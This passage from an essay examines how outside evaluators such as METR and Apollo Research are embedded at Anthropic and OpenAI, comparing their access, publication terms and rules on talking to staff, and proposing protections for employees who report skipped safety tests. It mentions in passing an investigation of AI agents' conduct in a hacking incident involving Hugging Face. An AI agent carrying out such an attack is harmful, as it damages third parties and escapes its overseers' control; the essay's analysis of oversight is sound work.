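Schuett acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits of internal audit, and that these benefits depend on whether senior managers act on its recommendations. Internal auditors are also employees, so reporting to the board does not protect them in practice if the chief executive sets their pay or can dismiss the head of their team. Reporting directly to the board may also be of little use when the complaint is about a chief executive who sits on it. A board committee without executives could hire the head of the audit team and receive such complaints itself.

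An outside auditor can check whether the internal team is handling staff reports properly. She could take a random sample of the reports it received, see what it did with them, and ask the people who made them whether its account is accurate. This requires far less access than reinvestigating every report. It would also show whether reports disappear between the internal team and the board, which neither the board nor the employees could easily discover on their own.

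### What evaluators could see in 2026

The Hugging Face attack led to an outside investigation at OpenAI. Two METR staff members and a METR contractor, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days there, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific reposted in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Semafor reports that they made three visits and uncovered about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a piece of text about the length of a short word).

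OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, 7 to 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Another excerpt from the report, in FIE-UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, lists what was out of scope, including earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation. The evaluators could establish a good deal about what the agents did, but the investigation was not designed to find out whether executives had ignored employees' warnings months before, the question about conduct that House Democrats later raised.

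According to the report, OpenAI redacted no information important to the evaluators' conclusions, except where explicitly noted. Including this statement is more useful than not mentioning redactions, because readers learn that the evaluators saw what was removed and judged whether it mattered. The statement cannot cover evidence that the evaluators never saw.

The terms of such work have varied a good deal. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post about that June's evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but that Anthropic had become more open in negotiations. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* includes that account and the terms Anthropic then announced.

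METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo Research's team at OpenAI are both embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with continuing access to its systems and people. The table compares the terms they work under. The information on Apollo comes mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), terms that Mowshowitz quotes, and UA.News' summary of press coverage, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

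| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Code, data, training results and models relevant to four agreed claims |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope, or that it withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
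| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has authorised, and can suggest others |

The detail about Anthropic's encouragement comes from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Not every evaluator at Anthropic gets these terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

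OpenAI's other evaluators have narrower jobs than Apollo. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An engineer who told an embedded evaluator about a skipped test could therefore find that her report was outside the scope of all four.

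METR seems better placed at Anthropic to receive such a report, because it can publish findings about the company's practices as well as its models. But most of what is public about the terms of this arrangement comes from Anthropic itself. A finding that seriously embarrassed the company would better show whether those terms hold in practice.

### What employees may tell an evaluator

The rules on conversations between assessors and employees matter most for combining audits with staff reports. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches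 Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her.

This rule removes much of the protection that an outside evaluator could offer. Even if Apollo did not name the engineer, OpenAI would learn that someone not on the list wanted to talk. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. That helps when assessors already know whom to ask for, but not when an employee they don't know has information they are unaware of.

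Apollo also needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, before it publishes what employees tell it. One employee's recollection may be wrong, so a careful auditor would want to corroborate it anyway. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. But asking for confirmation can expose the source. If Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm that staff used an untested model in March, managers learn that somebody mentioned it. The rule does the least harm where evaluators can check the claim in the logs without asking anyone.

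### The case for secrecy

The companies mainly argue that a leak could help competitors, criminals or foreign spies. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for accessing public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes precautions such as restricting most services to approved devices and letting researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to study.

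Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows the evidence to outside evaluators, who publish reasoned conclusions. It presents this access as a way to reconcile secrecy with accountability. The arrangement can work because it lets someone outside the company check evidence that readers cannot. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR says that it had seen five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's risk report, and that it tries to mark where its conclusions rely on non-public evidence.

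Critics reply that companies draw the boundary too widely. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October say its arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why evaluators were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised employee-like access. The three have a dispute with OpenAI, so they are not neutral, but others make a similar complaint about the industry. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. It adds that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

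Security is a better reason to limit what evaluators publish than to limit whom they talk to. Apollo's staff work inside OpenAI, and the company trusts them with unreleased models and training data. Letting them talk to one more engineer about whether a test ran would add little risk, but discussing architecture could add much more, because one person can remember the main idea of a new design and take it elsewhere. Anthropic's exclusion of architecture is therefore easier to defend than OpenAI's list of approved people. The exclusion still has a drawback, since a new architecture can make a model's thinking harder to monitor.

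### Rules that could protect both

With a written list of protected topics, an engineer would know what she can safely discuss. The list could include whether and when required tests ran, who approved exceptions, what incidents occurred, and whether the company gave evaluators complete evidence. Few of these facts would help a competitor build a better model. A second list would include what she must keep confidential, such as model weights, customer data and the details of unreleased architectures.

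Employees could handle many difficult cases by describing an effect without its cause. An engineer might tell an evaluator that a new model produces half as much readable reasoning as the last one, without explaining the design that caused the drop. The evaluator could then ask to measure the difference. The lists would still leave gaps, and nervous employees may treat anything unlisted as forbidden. The company should therefore say that employees may discuss an unlisted safety concern unless doing so clearly reveals something on the second list.

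Staff also need to know how they may communicate. A secure channel that both sides had approved would prevent disputes like the one over Korbak's use of Signal. Frightened employees will avoid a channel the company can read, but if messages disappear, nobody can later show whether secrets left the company. The evaluator could keep an encrypted archive that the company cannot open, and hand over particular messages only if an independent reviewer finds good reason to suspect a leak.

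That reviewer should be outside the chain of command and have enough technical knowledge to distinguish trade secrets from information that is merely embarrassing. She could settle disputes over what an engineer may discuss, preferably within days, so that a decision comes before a planned test is skipped. She should also have to review the dismissal of anyone who had recently spoken to an evaluator. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for dispute resolution and employee discussions, so the company could add these rules there. Their value depends mainly on whether someone outside OpenAI makes the final decisions.

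These rules would matter less if SB 53 protected an engineer's conversations with evaluators. Until it does, her protection depends largely on what the company has promised in writing and whether she can enforce it. The agreement between the company and the evaluator could state that she may enforce it. Otherwise she might not be able to, because she is not a party to it.

### Whether embedded evaluators stay independent

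An embedded evaluator who eats lunch with engineers every day will hear things that an occasional visitor would not, but she will also make friends with them and may judge their mistakes leniently. The factory study found that teams with a returning auditor recorded about 4% fewer violations. The effect could be larger for embedded evaluators, who spend far more time with the people they assess, although they may also detect more violations.

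METR reduces one source of pressure by taking no payment for risk assessments, although developers do give it access to their models and free use of them for its evaluations, research and engineering. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might one day be worth billions to the company it evaluates has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with it.

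Anthropic compares its arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of rotating examiners. He thinks six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Bank examiners also answer to a regulator, which can keep them there even if the bank dislikes their findings, whereas a developer that embeds evaluators voluntarily can decline to renew the arrangement.

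Rotation would limit how close evaluators become to the developer's staff. If METR replaced two of its six embedded evaluators every six months, each would stay for 18 months, and four experienced members would remain after every change. Partial rotation might not be enough to prevent close ties, but replacing everyone at once would lose the knowledge that makes embedding worthwhile.

A better safeguard might be to have a second team occasionally examine a sample of the same deployments without seeing the embedded team's conclusions. If the embedded team had found three violations in 40 deployments and the second team found six in the same 40, the board would have reason to ask what the embedded team had missed or excused. The second team could also interview staff again, because an engineer who has watched the embedded evaluators become friends with her manager may prefer to talk to someone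 who has never met him.
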